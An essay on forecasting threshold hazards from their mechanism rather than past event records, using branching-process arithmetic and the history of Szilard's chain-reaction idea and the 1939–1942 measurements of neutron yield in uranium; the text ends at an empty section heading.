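# Forecasting Threshold Hazards from Mechanism Instead of Past Events

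## Threshold hazards and why a clean record can mislead

A threshold hazard is a danger that grows by itself once some quantity passes a critical value, and is absent or self-limiting below that value. A lump of uranium is the standard example. In a small lump, each atom that splits causes less than one further split on average, because most of the neutrons escape or are absorbed without splitting another atom. Any chain of splits therefore soon dies out. In a large enough lump of suitable material, the average passes one and the chain grows. Infectious diseases have the same kind of threshold, which is crossed when each patient infects more than one other person on average.

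People usually judge a danger by its event record, the history of when the harmful event has and hasn't happened. Insurers, for example, price fire insurance from counts of past house fires. If a threshold hazard has never crossed its threshold, its record is blank whether the catastrophe is impossible or one small change away from happening. The alternative is to start from the mechanism, meaning the parts of the system and the interactions among them that produce the outcome. A mechanistic forecast is derived from a mechanism and measured properties of its parts, rather than from how often the event has happened. The physicist Leo Szilard reasoned this way in 1933 when he conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, which nobody had observed, and epidemiologists do so when they ask whether a new infection can cause an epidemic.

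### The arithmetic of a chain

In a branching process, each event causes a random number of new events, independently of the rest and with the same probabilities. Francis Galton developed the model with Henry William Watson in Victorian England to explain why the surnames of prominent families died out. In *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes*, Corral and Font-Clos (2012) apply it to earthquakes, in which one slipping patch of a fault can set off others, and note that it fits neutrons and bacteria equally well. The average number of new events each one causes is the multiplication factor, k. A system is subcritical if k is under 1 and supercritical if k is over 1.

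Start with a single event. It causes k new events on average, each of those causes k more, and so the second generation has k² events and generation n has kⁿ. Corral and Font-Clos prove that this holds however the individual numbers vary around their average. To get the expected size of the whole chain, add up the generations:

T = 1 + k + k² + k³ + …

Multiplying the series T = 1 + k + k² + … by k gives kT = k + k² + k³ + …, which is the same series without its first term. Subtracting kT from T therefore leaves T − kT = 1, so T = 1/(1 − k). This works only for k below 1, where the later terms shrink toward zero. The chain averages 2 events in all at k = 0.5, 10 at k = 0.9, and 100 at k = 0.99.

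| k | Average events in generation 10 | Average events in generation 100 | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | practically 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 100 |
| 1.05 | 1.6 | 131.5 | no limit |

Raising k from 0.5 to 0.9 adds eight events to the average chain. Raising it to 0.99 adds another ninety, and at 1 the average has no upper limit. At k = 1.05, the hundredth generation averages about 131 events, and the chain up to that point averages about 2,700. At k = 0.95, the same distance below the threshold, the hundredth generation averages 0.006 events and the whole chain averages 20.

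The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's training manual, the *General Electric Systems Technology Manual* (2011), works through the same sum for a reactor whose source adds 100 neutrons per generation. The neutron count levels off at 1,000 when k is 0.9 and at 2,000 when k is 0.95, but when k is exactly 1 it rises by 100 every generation without limit. These cases can be hard to tell apart at first. In the manual's tables, the count rises by 50, then 47, then 45 after k goes from 0.90 to 0.95, and by 100 each generation after k goes from 0.95 to 1. Over those three generations, an observer would see a rising count either way. According to the manual, operators have trouble spotting the moment of criticality, so they withdraw the control rods until the reactor is slightly supercritical and the rise is unmistakable.

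Corral and Font-Clos show that a chain is certain to die out if k is 1 or less (except when every event causes exactly one other), but a chain with k above 1 can also die out by chance. Miller's (2018) *A primer on the use of probability generating functions* gives a way to calculate how often. If the number of new infections per case follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of independent chance events, the probability of extinction is the smallest x between 0 and 1 that satisfies x = e^(k(x − 1)). For k = 1.05 this is about 0.906, so about nine chains in ten die out even though the system is supercritical, and ten separate chains would all die out 37% of the time. The average of 131 events in generation 100 combines many chains with no events and a few that average roughly 1,400. A system above the threshold is therefore fairly likely to have a clean record for a while.

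Real chains do not grow without limit. Miller's early-outbreak formulas apply while too few people are infected to use up the supply of people who can still catch the disease, and in a power reactor rising heat pushes k back down. The formula for T does not show where a chain will stop or how much harm it will do first. It also counts generations, which may last a tiny fraction of a second or a fortnight.

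### What a clean record can prove

A run of trials without an accident is still evidence. If the trials are independent and each carries the same chance p of harm, the chance that n of them all pass without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p still compatible with such a run at the usual 95% level satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

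Doctors know this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to use it when reporting a series of more than 30 patients with no deaths or complications. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, describe a hospital that moves 100 low-risk heart patients to beds without monitors and sees no cardiac arrests. The risk could still be as high as 3%, though they add that this is a worst case and the most likely value is much closer to zero.

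How much we can infer from a clean record depends heavily on what else we know. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) describe a new X-ray contrast agent that 167 patients have received without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk, twelve times the old agent's known risk of 0.15%. Bringing the bound down to the old agent's level would take 2,000 clean cases. But suppose a radiologist expects beforehand that the two agents carry about the same risk, and is 95% sure that the new one is less than five times as dangerous. Combined with the same 167 cases, this belief about how contrast agents behave lowers the upper bound sixteenfold, to 0.11%, and gives an average estimate of 0.022%.

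All of these figures hold only if patient 168 faces the same p as the first 167, and a threshold hazard breaks that condition. Suppose an engineer starts 1,000 chains at k = 0.9 and none of them runs away. The engineer can conclude that the chance of a runaway is under 0.3%. Enlarging the apparatus then raises k to 1.05. With Poisson-distributed offspring, about 9.4% of chains now run away, thirty times the bound. A million clean chains at k = 0.9 would not have helped, because they would only have tightened a bound that was already correct for k = 0.9 but does not apply to a process with a different p.

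Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of global catastrophes. They found that the estimates based on historical frequencies all assume an underlying regularity, which an abnormal or discontinuous change can destroy. For pandemics, they note that global air travel, megacities and factory farming might each make the past a poor guide. They also describe a bias that more record-keeping cannot remove, because a catastrophe that would have left nobody alive to record it cannot appear in anyone's records.

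When a hazard has never occurred, its probability can be estimated by extrapolating from smaller events of the same kind. The blogger titotal tries this in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, using a catalogue of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, whose death tolls follow a neat statistical curve. Extended to the entire human population, the curve gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years, but titotal advises readers not to take this figure very seriously. The data cover three orders of magnitude in deaths and the extrapolation covers seven more, so a very slight bend in the curve would change the answer a thousandfold. A count of deaths caused by AI would have a related defect, in titotal's view, because it would describe current technology rather than the future technology people worry about.

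A clean record is consistent with both a threshold hazard and no hazard, so anyone who claims that a threshold exists needs evidence from outside the record.

### Records of the parts

A mechanistic forecast uses data as well as theory. The data describe parts of the process, such as how many neutrons a splitting atom releases or how often a contact passes on an infection. Such events happen all the time below the threshold, so researchers can count them without waiting for a disaster.

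The NRC manual shows what this looks like when the parts are well known. It builds k for a reactor as a product of six factors and gives a typical value for each:

- 1.04 for the extra fissions that fast neutrons cause
- 0.865 for the share of neutrons that do not leak out while slowing down
- 0.800 for the share that escape capture while slowing down
- 0.861 for the share of slow neutrons that do not leak out
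- 0.799 for the share of absorbed slow neutrons that end up in the fuel
- 2.02 for the new neutrons per slow neutron absorbed in the fuel

The six factors multiply to k = 1.000, the value at which a reactor runs steadily. None of them is a frequency of runaway reactions, but they are enough to calculate what happens if, for example, an operator withdraws control rods, which absorb neutrons that would otherwise reach the fuel. If the fifth factor rises from 0.799 to 0.839, k rises to 1.05.

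Chains that died out are also informative, so a logbook with no epidemics can still contain a lot of information about transmission. If the chains averaged 10 events each, setting T to 10 in the formula gives k = 0.9. Miller describes a fuller version for disease, which uses the sizes of small outbreaks to estimate how the infection spreads.

When there is no chain reaction, analysts often split an unprecedented event into steps that do have precedents and multiply the probabilities. In an example from Beard and colleagues, influenza research starts a pandemic only if someone is infected in a laboratory and the infection is then not contained. Two groups of researchers estimated that risk with the same simple model, and their results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. Beard and colleagues conclude that people can approach the same historical data in very different ways. Splitting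 an event into steps with good records therefore helps only if analysts have some agreement on which records apply to which step.

### What a mechanistic forecast needs

Forecasting a threshold hazard has to start with identifying a self-reinforcing loop, in which each event produces something that causes more events of the same kind. In a reactor, each fission releases neutrons that can cause more fissions. Without such a loop, doubling the activity tends to double the harm, and the record of past events is a tolerable guide.

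The forecaster needs a threshold condition as well as a feedback loop, because every subcritical chain also has a loop. The condition must tie k to something people can observe or change. For a reactor, the NRC writes k as the value it would have in an infinitely large core, multiplied by the fraction of neutrons that do not leak out. A material with an infinite-core value of 1.1 stays subcritical as long as more than about 9% of its neutrons leak, and larger cores leak less. The condition explains why a small lump is harmless and predicts that a big one will behave differently.

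The forecast then needs measured values, which must be more precise the closer the system is to the threshold. If each of the six reactor factors were 1% off in the same direction, k would be off by about 6%. That error hardly matters when the estimated k is 2, but when the estimate is 1.00, the true value could be 0.94, which means chains of about 17 events, or 1.06, which means chains that can grow without limit.

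Since the forecast concerns conditions that nobody has yet produced, it also needs grounds for transfer, meaning reasons to apply what was measured in one setting to another. Some properties stay the same across settings. A uranium nucleus, for example, releases as many neutrons when it splits in a large lump as in a small one. Other properties change, even in physics. The NRC gives a typical fall in reactivity (the fractional distance of k from 1) of 0.0001 for each degree Fahrenheit that the reactor's water warms, so 100 degrees is enough to make a slightly supercritical core subcritical. A forecaster who works from parts can consider whether each part has stayed the same, and can often test it, whereas someone using the 3/n bound has to judge the whole system at once.

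Finally, someone has to search for what the model leaves out, because a model can put the threshold in the wrong place even if every part it includes is right. R0 is the multiplication factor of an infection when everyone is susceptible, and the textbook condition for growth is an R0 above 1. *Noise can lead to exponential epidemic spreading despite R0 below one* (2021) shows that when random fluctuations over time are included, the expected size of an outbreak can grow exponentially with R0 below 1, where simpler approximations predict decline. This can happen, for example, if k is equally likely to stay at 0.5 or at 1.3 for ten generations, for an average of 0.9. With k steady at 0.9, one initial event would lead to 0.35 events in the tenth generation. But ten generations at 0.5 lead to about 0.001 events and ten at 1.3 lead to 13.8, for an average of 6.9. An observer who knew only the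 exact average of k would have placed this system below the threshold.

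## What Szilard knew in 1933 and what he guessed

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, left Berlin within days of the Reichstag fire of February 1933 and settled in London. In *Reminiscences* (1968), he recalls reading a newspaper report that September of a speech in which Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, called atomic power "moonshine". He was still thinking about the speech when he stopped for a red light on Southampton Row. As he crossed the road, it occurred to him that an element that emitted two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction.

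Rutherford spoke on 11 September 1933 and *The Times* reported the speech the next day, so on this account the idea dates from mid-September. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, gives 12 September 1932, a year before the speech. In *Nuclear Fission*, Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) write that Szilard first visited Rutherford with a scheme for a chain reaction of charged particles, and that the cool reception may have turned his thoughts to neutrons. Szilard taped his recollections decades later, and the earliest document is a patent application from March 1934.

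### The state of knowledge in September 1933

Physicists had known for thirty years that atoms hold enormous energy, but they had no way to make one atom set off another. Badash and colleagues trace this point to Frederick Soddy, a chemist who had worked with Rutherford on radioactivity. Soon after 1903, Soddy was telling audiences that radioactive atoms differ from chemical explosives because one atom breaking up does not cause the next to break up.

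In early 1932 Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge announced two discoveries. James Chadwick identified the neutron, a particle with almost the same mass as the proton but no electric charge. Nuclei are positively charged and repel protons, but a neutron can enter without being repelled. John Cockcroft and E. T. S. Walton built a machine that fired protons at lithium and split its nuclei into pairs of helium nuclei.

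By the time of Rutherford's speech, physicists also knew that nuclear reactions could release neutrons and that neutrons could cause nuclear reactions. The account of the meeting in Nature (1933) describes beryllium giving off a neutron when a helium nucleus strikes it, and oxygen and nitrogen giving off helium nuclei when neutrons strike them. Nobody had seen a reaction in which one neutron went in and two came out.

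The idea of a chain reaction came from chemistry, where one step produces a reactive fragment that sets off the next. Szilard thought the nuclear version would not resemble the chemical one much, but the likeness was close enough that he took his idea to a chemist when physicists showed no interest.

### Rutherford's calculation

Rutherford also reasoned from a mechanism when he dismissed atomic power. The physics blog post *Advent calendar #23* (Backreaction, 2011) quotes the *Times* report, in which Rutherford accepts that a single transformation can release far more energy than the proton brought in. He objected that there would be no energy gain on average.

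The objection is easy to check with figures he gave in a 1936 lecture, which Badash and colleagues report. A proton that splits a lithium nucleus releases about 17 million electronvolts, but only one proton in 100 million splits one. Accelerating 100 million protons to even 20,000 electronvolts each takes 2 trillion electronvolts, more than 100,000 times the energy released by the one split. Most of the protons lose their energy to the electrons they pass.

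This reasoning holds for any process in which an outside machine has to supply the energy for every projectile. The multiplication factor k is then zero, because no reaction causes another. The reasoning also shows that Rutherford was right to reject the scheme Szilard reportedly took to Cambridge, in which helium nuclei would knock protons out of light elements and the protons would split lithium into more helium nuclei. Reactions in that scheme can cause further reactions, but if only one proton in 100 million splits a lithium nucleus, and each split yields two helium nuclei, k cannot exceed 0.00000002 even if every helium nucleus releases a new proton.

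The calculation does not cover a reaction that makes its own projectiles and wastes few of them. Europhysics News (2011) makes the same distinction, saying that the moonshine remark is true of a single reaction but that a chain reaction changes the situation. Whether Rutherford overreached therefore depends on which report of his words one trusts. Badash and colleagues quote a version limited to "the means at present at our disposal", which was correct. The editors of Szilard's recollections reprint another, from a 1939 biography, in which Rutherford doubts that anyone will ever control atomic energy to a commercially useful extent, a conclusion that the figures for protons could not support.

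Rutherford's second argument was weaker. He told the chemist Arthur Smithells not to worry about runaway atomic disintegration, because if it were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". This argument relies on the record of past events. The Earth's long history is good evidence about arrangements of matter that have occurred naturally, but it could not rule out a chain reaction in a purified material that had never existed in nature.

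Rutherford may have been less certain in private. Around 1930 he told the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence that nuclear transformations might one day matter to the country's defence. In the 1936 lecture he said that slow neutrons opened new possibilities if someone could produce them in quantity with little energy. The historian John Jenkin, whose paper Backreaction summarises, argues that Rutherford foresaw a terrible weapon and deliberately played down the prospect. Badash and colleagues find the conversation about defence hard to interpret and leave open whether it was more than idle chatter.

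### A sound conditional

Szilard reasoned that if an element emitted two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of that element would sustain a chain reaction.

Getting from the "if" to the "then" takes very little physics. Let p be the share of neutrons that the element absorbs before they escape or something else captures them. Each absorbed neutron yields two, so k = 2p, and the chain grows once p is above one half. A larger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons, so p rises with size and, if the material is pure enough, eventually passes one half. Rutherford's objection does not apply, because the chain itself supplies all but the first few neutrons, and neutrons lose no energy to electrons.

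Anyone could have checked this conditional in 1933 without knowing whether such an element existed. Lev Landau, a Soviet theorist, reached it independently in 1934. When someone asked him whether nuclear energy was science fiction, he said that it seemed to be with charged particles, but that a reaction started by neutrons that released more neutrons would make it possible. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), Landau mentioned the idea to the physicist Rudolf Peierls but did not publish it.

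The "if" was a guess, since no experiment had shown any element doing what Szilard needed. He did have a reason to suspect beryllium, because its published mass was large enough for the nucleus to break into two helium nuclei and a neutron with energy left over. Beryllium does not fall apart by itself, so he supposed that a neutron might have to trigger the breakup. But the masses could show only that the breakup was energetically possible, not that it happened. The physicist Hans Bethe later found that the published mass of helium was wrong, and with the correct value beryllium is stable.

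### The patent

Szilard put his ideas into a series of British patent applications. *Process of Producing Radio-Active Elements* (Szilard, 1939), the American patent that claims priority from the first application, dates it to 12 March 1934. Gene Dannen, who has researched Szilard's patents for years, dates it to 10 March. Szilard filed a separate application for the chain reaction in late June 1934, extended it in early July and completed it on 9 April 1935. The Patent Office accepted it in March 1936 as GB 630,726 but kept it secret at Szilard's request. It was published on 28 September 1949.

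In a 2014 post on The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein went through the text and found most of it confused. Szilard's main example, which he called a "doublet chain", alternates between ordinary neutrons and two-neutron particles. Carbon-12 absorbs a two-neutron particle, turns into carbon-13 and releases a single neutron. Beryllium-9 absorbs that neutron, turns into beryllium-8 and releases a two-neutron particle, which can start the next round. Wellerstein calculates that one round would yield about 3.3 million electronvolts, compared with roughly 200 million for the fission of one uranium nucleus.

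The scheme requires double neutrons to be stable, and they are not. It would have failed even if they were. Each round uses up one double neutron and makes one, so k is 1 if no particles escape and below 1 otherwise. If 5% of the particles are lost at each of the two steps, k is about 0.90 and the chain lasts about ten rounds on average. Such a device would amplify the beam of particles supplied to it and stop soon after the beam did.

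Szilard also described a chain that could grow, in which beryllium absorbs one neutron and releases two. Wellerstein objects that this reaction consumes 1.67 million electronvolts each time. A neutron that starts with 10 million electronvolts can supply the energy for at most five such reactions, however that energy is divided among its descendants. The conditional must therefore also require that the new neutrons can cause the next reaction, because a material that emits two neutrons for each one it absorbs can still fail to sustain a chain if the reaction consumes more energy than it releases.

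Szilard came closest to the truth in a passage of his March 1934 application that is missing from the published patent. He wrote there that chains of ordinary neutrons alone require a "metastable" element, meaning one heavy enough to release energy by breaking into parts, and he gave uranium and thorium as examples. He was right about uranium, but his evidence for its instability was that it emits alpha particles (helium nuclei), which many elements do without being able to sustain a chain. In the later papers, uranium appears as a target for producing X-rays.

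It is unclear who removed the passage. Wellerstein infers from the editors of Szilard's collected works that Szilard did it himself. In the comments below Wellerstein's post, Dannen thinks a patent examiner probably disallowed it, and points out that single-neutron chains still appear in the April 1935 specification. The official file might settle the question, but the British government could not find it when Dannen asked.

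### The critical thickness

Accounts also conflict on whether the patent describes a bomb. The Nuclear Weapon Archive calls it a patent for the atomic bomb and says it included the concept of critical mass. Wellerstein found no bomb in it, and Dannen replied by quoting a sentence about an explosion.

An undated draft in Szilard's papers, *Transmutation of chemical elements*, goes further into the threshold than any of these descriptions suggest. Szilard considers a hollow sphere of reacting material with a source of neutrons inside and writes an equation for s, the density of neutrons at distance r from the centre:

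D · d²(rs)/dr² + A · (rs) = 0

The first term describes neutrons spreading out and the second describes new ones appearing. He sets D = aw/3 and A = w/(fa), where a is the average distance a neutron travels between collisions, w is its average speed, and f is the average number of collisions needed to produce one new neutron.

The equation is easiest to solve for a solid ball. The quantity rs has to be zero at the centre, where r is zero, and also at the surface, where neutrons escape and s falls to about zero. Between these points it follows half of a sine wave, which fits exactly when the radius is

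R = π√(D/A) = πa√(f/3)

If one collision in three produces a new neutron, the critical radius is about 3.1 times the distance between collisions. If only one in twelve does, the radius doubles and the ball needs eight times as much material. The speed w cancels out, so it affects how fast the reaction grows but not whether it grows.

Szilard calls the corresponding figure for his hollow sphere the critical thickness. Close to it, he writes, a very weak source could lead to a thousand or more times as many neutrons as it supplied. The formula T = 1/(1 − k) from the previous section gives a thousandfold multiplication at k = 0.999. Surrounding the sphere with water or lead would lower the critical thickness by scattering neutrons back. Above the critical thickness, Szilard writes, "we can produce an explosion".

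Dannen is therefore right that Szilard had worked out the threshold and what would happen beyond it. But this work contains no weapon design, and Wellerstein argues that Szilard could not have known whether his reactions were fast enough to release much energy before the material flew apart. Szilard also had no value for f to put into the formula, since f is a measured property of a particular material and he had no material that worked.

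### The search for an element

Szilard first wanted to test beryllium. He told the physicist Patrick Blackett that they should get a large mass of it, and Blackett answered that Szilard might find money for such fantastic ideas in Russia but would not in England. Szilard then planned to test all 92 elements and hire someone for the tedious part. He asked Chaim Weizmann, the chemist and Zionist leader, for £2,000. Weizmann consulted the physical chemist Michael Polanyi, who thought the experiment ought to be done, but Weizmann could not raise the money.

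In the summer of 1934 Szilard borrowed radium from St Bartholomew's Hospital in London and, with T. A. Chalmers, a physicist there, showed that its gamma rays knock neutrons out of beryllium. This established his reputation as a nuclear physicist and later gave him a useful source of slow neutrons, but beryllium still did not multiply them. In 1938 he spent two weeks in Rochester, New York, studying indium, which seemed to have more radioactive forms than it should. The explanation did not involve neutrons splitting the nucleus. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty and asked to withdraw the patent he had assigned to it, because he could not make the process work.

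That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. The uranium nucleus had split into two large pieces. Szilard cancelled his withdrawal by telegram on 26 January 1939.

Physicists had been splitting uranium for over four years by then. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded it with neutrons in 1934 and believed they were making heavier elements. Ida Noddack suggested in the same year that the nucleus might be breaking up, but Ord notes that she offered no proof and that her paper had little influence. Szilard had worked out what a process of that kind could do by the end of 1934, but nobody had connected his work with Fermi's fission experiments and Noddack's suggestion.

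### After the discovery of fission

Once physicists knew that uranium splits, many of them quickly saw that a chain reaction might be possible. Szilard heard the news from his friend Eugene Wigner at Princeton in January. He reasoned that the fragments would have too much mass for their charge and so must shed neutrons. Ord finds that Fermi, the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of the chain reaction independently within about a week. Oppenheimer had at first offered a proof that fission was impossible. He changed his mind when a colleague showed him the signals on an oscilloscope, and within minutes he suggested that fission should also release neutrons.

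Ord counts only two people, Szilard and Landau, who had seen the possibility in the six years before. John Dunning of Columbia University may have been a third. Badash and colleagues quote his laboratory notebook for 26 January 1939, in which he wrote that he had been considering a self-perpetuating neutron reaction since 1932–35.

Otto Frisch, who had worked out the physics of fission with his aunt Lise Meitner, missed the possibility of a chain reaction. When a colleague in Copenhagen suggested it, Frisch replied in effect that uranium ore would then have blown up long ago. This was Rutherford's argument about the ancient planet, with the same flaw. Ore is not pure uranium in a well-chosen arrangement, so its survival did not show what such an arrangement would do.

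Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility. When the physicist Isidor Rabi pressed him for a figure, he said 10%. Rabi answered that 10% was not remote if it meant they might die. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while he thought it meant taking precautions as though the reaction would happen. Within weeks, experiments in Paris and New York showed that fission releases enough neutrons to make a chain reaction plausible.

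### Were contemporaries right to ignore him?

In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (Grace, 2014), Wellerstein says that Szilard's contemporaries were neither fools nor unimaginative. Szilard was asking for money and attention for a nuclear process that nobody had observed. His particles were hypothetical, and some of his reactions would have consumed energy. Wellerstein regards the mention of uranium as a coincidence, because Szilard named it for a bad reason and did not imagine fission. He accuses admirers of using hindsight to pick the correct ideas out of many errors. In his view, the early work became useful only in 1939, when Szilard was better prepared than anyone to see what fission meant.

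Dannen argues that Szilard's mistakes were reasonable given the physics of 1934. Rutherford had proposed double neutrons in 1920, and on the published masses the beryllium reaction should have released energy. Dannen also defends the vague language as good patent practice, because an inventor who names one particle leaves rivals free to claim another. Nor can flaws in the applications explain the lack of interest from other physicists, who had not read them and doubted that atomic energy was possible at all. Badash and colleagues provide support for this, quoting Niels Bohr as saying in 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the goal seemed.

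Wellerstein has the stronger argument about belief, because a physicist who gave Szilard's "if" a low probability in 1934 was reading the evidence correctly. Refusing to test it is harder to defend. Szilard had identified one quantity that mattered, the number of neutrons released for each one absorbed, and his plan to test every element would have reached uranium even though his theory of uranium was wrong. Dannen believes that Szilard would have found the extra neutrons if he had tried, and that his real mistake was to trust colleagues who said they understood uranium's behavior.

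That may be too generous. Wellerstein does not rate Szilard highly as an experimenter, and several of the best laboratories in Europe studied uranium for years without recognising fission. But those laboratories were trying to identify new radioactive substances, whereas Szilard would have been looking for neutrons. A patron with £2,000 in 1934 would also have had other long shots to consider, and we remember this one because it worked.

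### What his foresight achieved

Szilard's predictions were more successful than his precautions. Katja Grace examined both for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wanted to know whether the case held lessons for advanced AI. According to her 2015 findings, summarised in MIRI's *New report*, Szilard correctly predicted that a chain reaction was possible, that it could yield a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, and that such bombs could matter in the conflict with Germany.

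Szilard said later that he had wanted the patent kept secret because a working chain reaction could set off violent explosions. He knew of this danger from H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. Wellerstein thinks Szilard was trying to interest the British military. Grace could not tell which he intended, but found that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor drew the military's attention to it.

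His 1939 campaign to persuade physicists not to publish worked better for a while. He got many sensitive results held back, and his example seems to have encouraged others. The effort largely collapsed when Joliot-Curie published his group's measurements of neutrons from fission. According to Grace, that publication led several governments to start weapons programmes. Self-censorship among physicists became fairly complete only more than a year later, according to Physics Today's *Scientists with a secret*. Grace concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, though it fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons.

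In August 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt by letter that nuclear weapons were feasible, and the government set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium in response. Grace finds no sign that this committee caused the later acceleration of the American programme. Wellerstein credits a 1941 British report, which concluded that the United States could build a bomb without great difficulty.

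## How the chain reaction was measured before it happened, 1939 to 1942

Szilard reasoned in 1933 that a chain reaction would require an element that releases more neutrons than it absorbs. The discovery of fission made uranium a candidate, but physicists did not yet know how many neutrons each split nucleus releases, or how many of those split other nuclei. Over the next four years they measured both, using apparatus in which every chain died out.

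### Counting neutrons in 1939

Experimenters split uranium by firing neutrons at it, so they had to distinguish the neutrons it released from the ones they had supplied. Szilard and Zinn (1939), in *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons*, distinguished the two by speed. At Columbia University, they used paraffin wax to slow the neutrons from a radium and beryllium source, and exposed 2.3 kg of uranium oxide to them. A helium-filled chamber nearby registered only fast neutrons. It gave about 50 pulses a minute, but only 5 when the uranium was covered with a sheet of cadmium, which absorbs slow neutrons. The other 45 had to come from fast neutrons released by the uranium.

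To count the fissions, they replaced the helium chamber with one lined with uranium oxide, which recorded 45 fissions a minute. Fragments could escape only from the top 0.13 g of the lining, so they scaled the count up to about 800,000 fissions a minute for the full 2.3 kg of oxide. After allowing for the small fraction of neutrons that the helium chamber detected, they roughly estimated two neutrons per fission.

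In Paris, Hans von Halban, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Lew Kowarski tested whether uranium increased the total number of slow neutrons in a tank of water. They put a neutron source in the middle of the tank, with and without uranium in the water, and measured the density of slow neutrons at different distances from the centre. They then added up these densities, weighted by the volume of water at each distance, to get the total. It was about 5% higher with uranium. To convert this surplus into neutrons per fission, they also needed the probability of fission, which nobody knew well. They reported 3.5 ± 0.7 neutrons per fission.

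A slightly lopsided arrangement could produce a false neutron surplus of 5%. Anderson, Fermi and Szilard (1939), in *Neutron Production and Absorption in Uranium*, avoided this problem by dissolving manganese sulphate in their 540-litre tank. Manganese becomes radioactive when it absorbs slow neutrons, so they could stir the solution and measure one sample. They compared 52 empty cans with the same cans holding about 200 kg of uranium oxide, and found that the radioactivity was about 10% higher with the uranium.

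Of every 100 neutrons from the source, the uranium absorbed about 50 after they had slowed down, which left 50 for the solution. The solution absorbed 110, so the uranium must have released 60, a yield of 1.2 for each neutron it absorbed. Anderson and his colleagues raised this estimate to perhaps 1.5, because uranium also captures some neutrons at intermediate speeds without releasing any.

This last figure counts neutrons released per absorption. It should be lower than the yield per fission, because uranium absorbs some slow neutrons without splitting. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (Chadwick, 2021) gives a modern value of 2.41 for the yield per fission.

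| Experiment | What it measured | 1939 result | Modern value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halban, Joliot-Curie and Kowarski | Neutrons per fission | 3.5 ± 0.7 | 2.41 |
| Szilard and Zinn | Neutrons per fission | about 2 | 2.41 |
| Anderson, Fermi and Szilard | Neutrons per slow neutron absorbed in natural uranium | about 1.5 | about 1.3 |

The modern value lies outside the Paris group's error range, but all three experiments put the yield above one. By May 1939 Adler and von Halban (1939), in *Control of the Chain Reaction involved in Fission of the Uranium Nucleus*, were discussing the danger that a uranium system might explode.

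### Building k from separate factors

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that slow neutrons split. The rest is almost all uranium-238, which tends to capture neutrons as they slow down. *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020) reports that a slow neutron is over 200 times more likely to split a given uranium-235 nucleus than to be captured by a given uranium-238 nucleus. This difference is enough to make up for the rarity of uranium-235. A chain reaction in natural uranium therefore needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them.

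Water was the obvious choice for slowing neutrons, but its hydrogen also absorbs them. Anderson and colleagues saw that using less water would reduce this loss but give uranium-238 more chance to capture neutrons as they slowed. They could not tell whether even the best mixture of uranium and water would sustain a chain reaction. On 3 July 1939, the day the journal received their paper, Szilard wrote to Fermi proposing lumps of uranium in graphite, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive.

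The four-factor formula gives k for a pile so large that no neutrons leak out. It has the same form as the six-factor product for a power reactor in the first section, without the two leakage factors:

k = f × η × ε × p

Suppose 1,000 slow neutrons are moving about in a very large pile of uranium and graphite.

- The uranium absorbs 870 of them and the graphite absorbs the rest, so f is 0.87.
- Each absorption in uranium yields 1.33 new neutrons on average (η), which makes 1,157.
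- Some of these cause extra fissions while they are still fast. This adds 3% (ε = 1.03) and brings the total to 1,192.
- About 88.5% escape capture while slowing down (p = 0.885), which leaves 1,055 slow neutrons.

So k is about 1.05. The values of f and p come from the wartime report on the Chicago pile, *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952), though its value for p also includes a little leakage. The other two are modern textbook values.

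If impurities in the graphite lowered f from 0.87 to 0.82, k would fall to 0.99 and no pile of that material would work at any size. Fermi's group therefore measured the losses one at a time. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official American history, reports that by the spring of 1940 the group had better figures for absorption in carbon, capture in uranium-238 and the slowing of neutrons in graphite. To test graphite, they stacked it in a column above a neutron source and put indium foils at different heights. The foils became radioactive in proportion to the neutrons around them, and the more neutrons the graphite absorbed, the faster the readings fell with height.

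Germany's programme abandoned graphite because of an error in the same measurement. In January 1941 the physicist Walther Bothe concluded that graphite captured too many neutrons to serve as a moderator, a result Reed attributes to an experimental mistake. The Germans then turned to heavy water, which was hard to obtain, and never achieved a self-sustaining reaction.

### Testing a large pile with a small one

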